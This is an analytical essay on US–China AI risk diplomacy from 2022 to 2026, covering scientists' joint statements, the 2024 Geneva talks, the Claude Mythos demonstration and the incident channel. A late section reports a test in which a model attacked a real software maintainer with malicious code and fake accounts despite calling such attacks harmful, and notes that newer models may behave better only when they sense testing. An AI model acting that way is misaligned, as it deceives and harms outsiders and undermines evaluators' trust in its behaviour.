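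The evidence suggests that some American officials are more worried about AI than their public statements indicate, and more of them have said so since 2025. Anecdotes from dinners cannot establish whether they are a large hidden majority or a few dozen people whom campaigners keep meeting. An anonymous survey of members of Congress and senior officials, run by an organisation with no position on AI, would provide better evidence than another year of such anecdotes.

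### Chinese officials

Outsiders know much less about what Chinese officials think. There seems to be no Chinese equivalent of the survey of American security experts. The evidence comes mostly from visitors' accounts, such as those of Mallaby's conversations and Beall's meetings in Beijing, and these have all the weaknesses of Soares's account.

Speaking out is also more dangerous in China. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about what turned out to be COVID-19. An official who publicly contradicted the Communist Party's plans for AI could lose their career or face worse punishment, so officials' thresholds for speaking out are probably high, and their silence is very weak evidence of what they believe. Kuran's theory fits such a system better than it fits Washington, where members of Congress can build careers on disagreeing with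 the president.

Statements of concern are also hard to interpret. When Xi says that AI must stay under human control, it becomes safe for lower officials to repeat it and perhaps unwise not to, so fifty speeches on AI safety may reflect one person's view. Open concern could also spread faster in China than in the United States, since one speech by Xi can lower every official's threshold for voicing it on the same day.

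Even ordinary survey answers need careful interpretation. In Mildenberger and Tingley's survey, 98 per cent of Chinese respondents said the world was warming, but this was also their government's position, and the Chinese questionnaire had no "don't know" option.

A Chinese official who expresses fear about AI to an American in private may be taking a risk by being frank, or may have permission to sound frank because Beijing wants Washington to hear it. An authorized remark still deserves attention, since a government that sends such a message may be looking for a deal. But it reflects what Beijing wants Americans to think, and the official's own opinion remains unknown.

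## Expert warnings and official talks on AI, 2022 to early 2026

Between 2023 and early 2026, Chinese and Western scientists signed a series of joint warnings about AI, and the American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on the subject. No disaster had forced them to, so these years are the closest thing to a test of whether gradual shared belief can lead states to take AI risk seriously.

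The period began with a mild surprise. On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could write essays and computer code, and millions of people were soon using it. The release had no victims, so it resembles one of Kingdon's symbols more than a focusing event. People who had never thought about AI could now see for themselves that it might become very capable. They could take that as a reason for caution or for haste, and companies in the United States and China hurried to build rivals. The two governments were already at odds over AI because the United States had banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China that October. Chinese officials would bring up the ban once talks began.

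### What the scientists signed

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement. Its signers wanted the world to treat possible human extinction caused by AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signers. Both had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed.

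The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the worst dangers, and that the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. Kuran's model predicts that this would make it easier to speak up, and *Statement on AI Extinction*, an online forum post, argues that it did. According to the post, ChatGPT had made it respectable to say that AI could be very capable, and the statement made it respectable to talk about the risk of extinction.

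The sentence was easy to agree on because it left out how AI might kill everyone and what anyone should do about it. The signers had no common policy, so by Haas's definition they were not yet an epistemic community. They also did not speak for their whole profession. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. In it, 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

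Chinese and Western scientists agreed on more than this in a series of Track 2 meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Bengio started them in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Yao has also won the Turing Award, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Tsinghua's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) counts five meetings, the latest mostly about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The table gives the first four and the two best-known public statements.

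| Date | Statement | Signers include | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis | The risk of extinction should be a global priority |
| October 2023 | Dialogue in Oxford | Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang | Companies should spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| March 2024 | Dialogue in Beijing | Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Yao, Zhang | Governments should set red lines for AI |
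| September 2024 | Dialogue in Venice | Hinton, Yao | AI safety is a global public good |
| July 2025 | Dialogue in Shanghai | Hinton, Yao | Countries should cooperate against AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Yao, Zhang | Nobody should build superintelligence until experts agree it is safe |

In Beijing the scientists listed things that no AI system should do, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. The next day they presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. After the Venice meeting, Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the group's statements in making policy, as quoted in another of the organisers' announcements, *Scientists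 Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. Both claims come from people who wanted the dialogues to look influential, and neither identifies a policy that changed.

Six statements also make the movement look broader than it was, because the same few people signed most of them. This may not matter much, since the scientists who argued about missile defences in the 1960s were also a small group.

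As the demands grew, the heads of some leading AI companies stopped signing. Signers of the October 2025 statement wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely, along with strong public support. The Future of Life Institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and seven former members of Congress. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* highlighted Yao and Zhang, who signed during their country's race with the United States. Altman and Hassabis, who had signed in 2023, did not sign this time, although some researchers at their companies did. Scher and colleagues have drafted an international agreement to carry out such a prohibition, but they concede that the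 political will for it does not exist, so in Kingdon's terms the politics were not ready for the proposal.

### Bletchley and Woodside

Governments first took up the subject together at Bletchley Park in England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and of the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and listed problems of control among the possible causes. China's government thus formally acknowledged the danger only five months after the extinction statement. The countries promised to study the risks together and to keep meeting, while each made policies suited to its own circumstances, but none promised to stop or delay anything.

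The British government also asked Bengio to lead a report on the state of the science, according to a statement to the UK Parliament. This became the International AI Safety Report. It resembles the IPCC's reports, but governments do not approve it line by line, so officials can nominate an adviser to it without accepting its conclusions. The interim version, published in May 2024 for a second summit, in Seoul, called the future course of AI "remarkably uncertain". The head of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, quoted this at the summit and argued that such uncertainty was itself a reason to agree on red lines.

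Two weeks after Bletchley, Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, which affirms the need for government talks on the risks of advanced systems. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this a "modest deliverable" and noted that the Chinese account was vaguer, listing AI beside subjects like drug enforcement.

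Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, later told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, had seemed convinced in private that AI required some cooperation, though they felt much less urgency than the Americans did. The May 2026 story, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, adds that the two Chinese leaders appeared serious about setting up an emergency line for AI.

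### Seven hours in Geneva

The talks the presidents had promised took place at a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024. The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side met for seven hours.

The two delegations saw the meeting differently. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology official, and Seth Center, a State Department envoy for emerging technology, led the Americans. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese. Soon afterwards, a Chinese analyst who writes the newsletter Geopolitechs noted that the ministry's arms control department, which normally handles negotiations on AI, had not been in charge. The analyst concluded that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with Washington, while the Americans saw it as a professional exchange about risk. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously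 Impossible AI Conversation*, draws a sharper contrast, saying that the Americans brought technical experts and the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. This slightly oversimplifies the Chinese delegation, because the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) also lists Chinese officials from the ministries for science and industry and from the agency that regulates the internet.

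Four people who attended the meeting told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic, almost theoretical, and quickly turned to export controls. The four are anonymous, and the story gives the American side's view. But the account on the Chinese government's website, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), is consistent with theirs. It records a protest against American "restrictions and repression" and does not mention loss of control. The Americans also complained about China's misuse of AI.

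Suspicion probably explains part of the Chinese response. Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The United States had tightened its chip controls in October 2023, a month before Woodside. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder why a government trying to hold back China's AI also wanted to discuss the dangers of AI advancing too fast.

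Sullivan also thought the Chinese found extreme risks abstract because their companies were working mainly on putting AI into factories and services. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts this. He points out that the leaders of China's top AI laboratories watch American work closely and complain that they lack the computing power to keep up. If he is right, the talk of "academic" risks was partly a bargaining position and is weak evidence of what the officials believed.

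Poor preparation made matters worse. Ryan Hass, a former White House official who heads the China centre at the Brookings Institution, calls the meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) because the two sides arrived without an agreed agenda. At about the same time, American and Chinese experts were holding Track 2 talks in Thailand, which DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described as well planned and more searching than the official meeting. Those experts could have helped to prepare a common agenda.

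### A sentence about nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima for the last time as presidents. They agreed that human beings must keep control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024).

Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, though it is hard to imagine a government arguing the opposite. Chinese officials distrusted American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar wording in international bodies, so China distanced itself somewhat from Russia by agreeing to it.

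The Los Angeles Times story overstates the agreement by describing it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Either country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or suggest targets, as long as a person decided whether to fire. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). Concordia AI also credits the Geneva talks with producing the sentence. The talks may have helped, but if the negotiations over the sentence took more than a year, those negotiations began before Woodside.

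Bletchley and Lima each score 3 on the scale of outcomes, while Woodside and Geneva each score 1. Nobody set up a crisis channel, even though Xi had apparently favoured one. Neither country gave up anything it is known to have been doing or planning.

### The cooling of 2025

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that it did not seem particularly interested. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones and had apparently cost far less to train. The release surprised Washington more than ChatGPT had, and many American politicians concluded that they had to move faster. At an AI summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed.

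For most of that year, the American and Chinese governments' negotiations on AI were about chips, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (2026). The Geneva meeting remained their only official talks on AI risk for two years. Haas expects that experts who gain government posts can keep a policy going after the politics change, but the American AI Safety Institute was only about a year old when Trump took office. His administration kept the institute but removed "safety" from its name. Even under Biden, the institute had hosted its foreign counterparts in San Francisco without inviting China.

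Chinese and Western groups also continued to meet unofficially. According to a column carried by Jewish World Review in September 2026, they had held a dozen discussions since 2023, some of them with officials attending in a private capacity. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have run a dialogue on AI and national security since about 2019. David Edelman, another former official who takes part, says that governments have "total deniability" about what such groups propose, so participants can try out ideas that officials could not risk raising. He adds that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues of their own.

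The two sides still understood the danger differently after these conversations. The Geopolitechs analyst, who has attended several of them, wrote in May 2026 that people in Chinese government and industry associated "AI safety" mainly with chip restrictions, content rules and copyright, while Americans meant catastrophes and loss of control. Some Chinese experts asked why a country without a federal AI law should lead the discussion.

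### Was Chinese opinion moving?

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collected public statements on extreme risks from both countries. Computer scientists at Peking University had written that if AI began improving itself explosively, the default result would "inevitably be catastrophic". A national standards committee had told Chinese companies to be careful with models able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, though the same document covered content that violates socialist values at much greater length. Wasil and Durgin searched only for statements that acknowledged the danger, so they could show that such views existed in China but not how common they were. They describe the Chinese scholars who worry about human extinction as an influential minority.

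By early 2026 there were stronger signs that Chinese experts were concerned about extreme risks from AI. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for these risks, and that a co-founder of the American company Anthropic found the results similar to his own company's. In January Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume, and in February the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI. Concordia AI, which reports both remarks, warns that Chinese experts' views are not government policy.

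Zhao's and Fu's statements are useful evidence because they predate April 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos alarmed officials in both countries. Later statements are harder to interpret because they may reflect that shock. In May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Beijing think tank, warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Its researchers' citation of the International AI Safety Report fits the gradual route, but they also gave Mythos as an example. In late April, also after the shock, three American researchers visited China to discuss loss of control. They wrote in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* that they came home convinced there was a basis for structured dialogue.

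Outsiders can do little more than guess how far any of this reached China's leaders. Scientists briefed senior officials in 2024, a standards committee adopted some of their concerns, and Xi authorised the Geneva talks, but nobody outside the government can connect these events to one another. Evangelista found a draft memo about Pugwash among a Soviet scientist's papers, and a comparable Chinese document may take as long to surface.

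### Failure or groundwork

On the evidence available in March 2026, the gradual route was failing. Nearly three years after the extinction statement, the American and Chinese governments had produced some declarations and stopped meeting, which Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House call deadlock. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. The two sides had also worried at different times. When American officials raised loss of control in 2024, the Chinese called it academic, and by the time more Chinese experts were asking for talks, Washington had lost interest. Its interest returned within weeks of seeing Mythos, a change that is hard to attribute to gradual persuasion.

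The first argument for groundwork is that agreements take years to reach. Eight years passed between the first American paper on missile defence at Pugwash and the ABM Treaty, and Kosygin's reply at Glassboro was at least as discouraging as anything the Americans heard at the 2024 AI talks in Geneva. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed in May 2026 to hold a government dialogue on AI, which revived the earlier format. Hass could tell officials exactly which mistake to avoid. Sun proposed building on the Lima statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the understanding that Bessent described in November 2026 applies the same principle to military decisions in general.

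The nuclear sentence is the best evidence for this second view, because a later agreement closely resembles it. There is much less sign that governments have taken up the scientists' main concern, loss of control over AI. Bessent said in May that the new dialogue would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", which in practice means terrorists and criminals. Edelman had heard Chinese participants worry about such people in Track 2 talks, so the unofficial meetings may have helped to identify this common interest. But a government can worry about terrorists using AI without accepting that AI itself might escape control.

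To tell how much the earlier work contributed, researchers would need to know whether the people who briefed the 2026 negotiators had been in Geneva, attended the unofficial meetings or read Bengio's report.

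## Claude Mythos and the US–China talks of 2026

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos, but declined to put it on general sale. Mythos was very good at finding software flaws that nobody had noticed. Geopolitechs reported that it could apparently also combine them into working attacks. Most of the flaws had not been fixed, so Anthropic gave access only to its own researchers, a few trusted partners and security specialists it had vetted. Mythos had harmed nobody, so it counts as a capability demonstration. Within weeks the Trump administration, which had shown little interest in discussing AI risk with China, put AI on the agenda for a summit in Beijing.

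Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. They agreed on something about AI at each meeting, but they did not agree to limit the development of any AI system.

### From Mythos to Beijing

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, has them attack simulated company networks. The institute wrote in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that no model had beaten even its small, weakly defended network until an early version of Mythos did. Singapore's cybersecurity agency wrote to every operator of critical infrastructure in the country, asking boards and senior managers to reconsider their defences.

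On 24 April a US Treasury official told reporters that Trump and Xi would discuss AI in Beijing, including safety and the threat from non-state groups. Trump had accepted Xi's invitation the previous November, so Mythos did not cause the summit, though it may well have put AI on the agenda. In early May the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering regular talks, possibly covering unexpected model behaviour, autonomous military systems, and attacks by non-state groups using powerful open-source tools. Unexpected model behaviour is close to loss of control, which Chinese officials had dismissed as academic in Geneva two years earlier.

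At the summit in mid-May, the two leaders agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credited them with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework". In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford-based DigiChina, contributors were less sure what the new channels would lead to. An agreement to talk is a 1 on the scale of outcomes, and this one brought the two countries back to roughly where they had been in 2024.

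### Controls at home

Washington went much further with its own companies. In June an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that companies now need the government's permission in practice.

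This is the best evidence that American officials had changed their minds about something. Sixteen months after Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", the same administration took a leading American company's best products off the market for almost three weeks during a race with China. The request to OpenAI suggests this was more than a quarrel with one firm.

It is less clear what they had changed their minds about. Export controls are meant to keep technology away from foreigners, so their use suggests that officials saw these models more as weapons an enemy might obtain than as systems that might escape control. Officials may also have used them simply because the law already existed, much as Congress fell back on familiar measures after the school shootings that Birkland studied.

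By early November, the administration was also refusing to release information about its new AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Chinese officials therefore have no easy way to learn how strictly the United States checks its own models, so they have little reason to match its restraint.

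### The incident channel

Treasury Secretary Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. They focused on trade and AI (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). Berkowitz adds that, on AI, Bessent mainly wanted a channel for incidents. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry called their discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' system of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

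A few days later Trump and Xi formally established the dialogue and agreed to the channel. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of the eight, in an entry of three sentences. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which would be another 2 on the scale once they signed it.

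Those three sentences omit most of the details an incident channel would need. Bessent has said that each government should be able to alert the other quickly when a model from its own country is involved in a serious incident. But in mid-November the public still did not know how serious an incident had to be to warrant an alert, who would staff the channel, or what would happen afterward, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

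These gaps matter in ordinary cases. A Chinese company might publish a model that anyone can download, and criminals in a third country might use it to shut down American hospitals. It is unclear whether this would count as an incident involving a Chinese model, and Chinese officials might learn of it from the news. An American company might also find during a test that its model has tried to copy itself to an outside computer, and stop it. Chinese officials would want to know, but the company would probably not want to tell even its own government.

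The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after a crisis in which messages took hours to arrive, so both knew exactly what it was for. The United States and China have not yet been in a situation where they needed an AI channel and lacked one. Their AI channel rates a 2 on the scale of outcomes, but so far only on paper.

### Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to help the US and China share methods of testing advanced models and avoid misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

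The week of the next summit began badly. On 16 November a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about news that the United States and nine other countries had signed a declaration on AI. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive circles, the Chinese news site 界面 reported in *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). The same day, the US Commerce Department again tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

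Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later and did not go beyond talking about guardrails. Trump told NBC that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).

The understanding on military AI is more specific, although Bessent described it in three ways in a single interview carried by AsiaOne. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The broadest version would require a person to approve every target that a drone selected, while the narrowest would let a general order an attack and leave the rest to software. Generals already order major operations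 themselves, so neither country would have to change its practice to comply with the narrowest version.

It is uncertain whether the dialogue itself met that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the American text of September, in which the next exchange was due "by November". The Chinese text had "in November". Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by 5 December. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may have counted as the exchange. Officials may also have discussed AI at the first meeting of the two countries' new Board of Trade on 13 November, since September's session had taken place within trade talks. If there was a session, it led to no published rules for the channel, no reported exchange of test results, and no joint text.

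| Meeting | What the leaders agreed | Outcome | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | To hold a government dialogue on AI | 1 | What it should lead to |
| Washington, September | To establish the Super Intelligence Dialogue | 1 | Who takes part, and how often |
| Washington, September | To set up a channel for AI incidents | 2 | The threshold for an alert, staffing, what follows an alert |
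| Shenzhen, November | That minimum guardrails would be good | 1 | What the guardrails are |
| Shenzhen, November | That humans stay involved in military decisions that use AI | At most 3 | Which decisions, and how anyone would check |

The two presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What Trump said in public

On 14 September, ten days before Xi came to the White House, Trump called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). At the summit he agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner,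 *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026).

By early November Trump had said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). On 19 November he spoke to NBC about minimum guardrails and told other leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management. He also told the leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

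These statements contradict each other less than they seem to. Someone can think human extinction is a fantasy and still worry about hackers. Trump's one constant condition is that no rule may cause the United States to lose its lead, and everything he and Xi agreed to meets it.

Trump's remarks are a poor guide to what his government was doing, though. Its toughest known action came in June, three months before he called the danger a hoax. Perhaps the beliefs that mattered were those of Bessent and Commerce Department officials, and Trump let them act as long as they did not ask him to sound worried. Nobody outside the White House can confirm this. The mismatch between his remarks and his government's actions would fit the pattern of officials who fear more than their president will say, but it would also fit a government whose departments disagree.

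### Why the two governments talked

The Geopolitechs analyst thinks Mythos was a shock like Chernobyl and the Cuban missile crisis. The timing supports this. Official talks on AI risk had been frozen since 2024, and within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, the Treasury said AI was on the agenda. DeepSeek's success in 2025 had made American politicians want to develop AI faster, but in Mythos they saw something they would not want others to have. The shock also needed to change only the American position, because Chinese experts had been calling since January for official talks to resume.

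But the comparison with Chernobyl goes too far. The IAEA's board ordered two treaties less than four weeks after that accident, whereas five months after Mythos, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel but had not published any rules for it.

China's progress gave Washington a reason to involve Beijing. Estimates put Chinese models a year or less behind American ones in the spring of 2026. The US government's testing centre put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models, and the research group Epoch AI estimated an average lag of seven months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought China might be six to twelve months behind Mythos, which would mean a Chinese company having a similar model between October 2026 and April 2027.

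The analyst gives two ways this could have pushed the Americans to negotiate. One is that safety checks slow American companies down while Chinese ones catch up. This motive looks fairly weak. If the government delayed every American model by 30 days and China delayed none, an eight-month lead would shrink to about seven months. The loss would not grow with each release, because every model would be delayed by the same 30 days.

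The other motive is that American controls are useless if the same capability is available from China. Anthropic can keep Mythos away from criminals, but criminals will not need Mythos once they can download a Chinese equivalent. This reasoning is much stronger, and it matches Bessent's statement in May that the dialogue should keep powerful models away from non-state actors. It also explains why the Americans wanted to discuss pre-release testing.

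But the United States was also trying to widen the gap. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. He thought China was probably many years behind in making its own advanced chips, which would have given him less reason to seek an agreement.

Some Chinese observers noticed this too, and told the analyst that the United States proposes guardrails when its lead is small and applies pressure when its lead is large. Others feared that joint tests of AI models would be a way to spy on Chinese companies, as Khrushchev had feared that nuclear inspectors would spy. They also doubted that an American promise would outlast the president who made it. A deal between two great powers would also be hard to reconcile with China's claim to speak for developing countries. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports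 that on 28 September a foreign ministry spokesman welcomed further talks with the United States but said that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance.

Several of the ideas that the two governments took up had appeared earlier in the Track 2 talks. American participants had argued there for early warning, systems for reporting incidents and the sharing of information across borders. They had also proposed cooperation on testing, which would not require either country to hand over its models. The incident channel and Bessent's plan to share testing methods closely resemble these proposals. (The two governments have not taken up a more ambitious American idea, a built-in switch for shutting down dangerous models.)

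The hotline's resemblance to ideas from the unofficial talks is weak evidence that those talks influenced officials. A hotline is the first thing most people think of when two rivals worry about accidents, and journalists were calling this one a "red telephone" before the summit began. Officials could have taken the idea from the Cold War instead.

The two governments may also have agreed to talk about AI with very little belief in the danger. Both presidents wanted their meetings to go well. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes them holding hands and briefly hugging in Shenzhen. An AI dialogue is easy to announce because it annoys no industry and commits nobody to anything. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argues that Xi, facing a weak economy at home and hoping to avoid new American tariffs and export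 controls, used the May summit to extend the trade truce and buy time. A government with that aim would have reason to agree to AI talks even if it thought the danger was imaginary. China's foreign ministry spokesman said in September that the AI talks were part of building a stable relationship with the United States.

The choice of negotiators supports the same conclusion. Bessent and He are the two countries' trade negotiators, and neither is an AI specialist. One advantage is that trade officials meet regularly, whereas the Geneva talks of 2024 were never repeated. In Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make stability outlast the two leaders' friendship. The disadvantage is that AI safety could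 become something to trade for chips or soybeans, or could lapse if the tariff truce does.

Mythos probably explains why the Americans raised AI in April, and China's progress why they thought controls at home would not be enough. The summits were already scheduled, which helps explain why the agreements came quickly and contained so little. The diplomacy fits well with the claim that nobody believed in the danger, but that claim can't explain why the American government made a sacrifice in June that it did not have to make. Its actions suggest a real fear of what people might do with these models, but don't show a comparable fear of losing control of them. There is no equivalent evidence for China, because no one outside its government knows of any sacrifice it made in response to Mythos.

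### Why the incidents that followed brought no treaty

An actual incident in July might have been expected to speed up the talks, if a demonstration in April could start them. The UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its cybersecurity safeguards were switched off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

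It then replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

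For people who worry about loss of control, this was close to an ideal warning shot. A model had deceived a stranger on the open internet, which its testers had not intended, and a government had documented it. But it was easy to dismiss. Nobody was hurt, and the testers had turned the safeguards off themselves, so a sceptic could call it a badly designed test. Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute tried them, so the company seemed to be solving the problem already. Those models also remarked more often that they were being tested, and they may have behaved better only for that reason, but this is a subtle point to explain to a head of government.

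The incident also raised no issue for China and the United States to settle. A British institute had tested an American model, and the obvious remedies, safer test conditions and better training, were up to the institute and Anthropic.

The autumn cyberattacks did have victims. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI (CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of break-ins in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the spring rate, and many of these probably involved AI (Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, November 2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI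 cyberattacks*, December 2026).

These attacks caused far more damage than Mythos had, but they lacked the features that make an event focal. They were thousands of separate break-ins over several months, and there was no single day when leaders and the public learned of them together. In Kingdon's terms, they were a worsening indicator. The British centre also found nothing new in the methods. Attackers were using cheap open models, or resold access to better ones, to work faster and more persistently. The centre thought that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. That advice is sensible, but IT departments can follow it without a treaty.

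Even the largest theft of the season was ambiguous evidence of AI risk. In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea (The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, November 2026). The hackers had taken over one of Binance's own AI tools. But Ori Segal, a security executive quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), argued that only this step was new and that the others had needed no AI.

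A treaty against such attacks would also have divided the two governments. The most direct remedy would be stopping companies from publishing powerful models for anyone to download. The best models of that kind are Chinese, so a ban would hurt China most. Bessent was already blaming Chinese models for cyberattacks, and a Chinese official could see a proposal to restrict them as another attempt to hold back a competitor. Both countries also break into foreign computers to gather intelligence. AI makes this cheaper, so neither obviously wants to ban its use for this purpose.

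It is too early to say that the incidents changed nothing, since governments signed the test ban nine years after the Castle Bravo accident. But in December, still no major power had adopted a draft treaty as its own.

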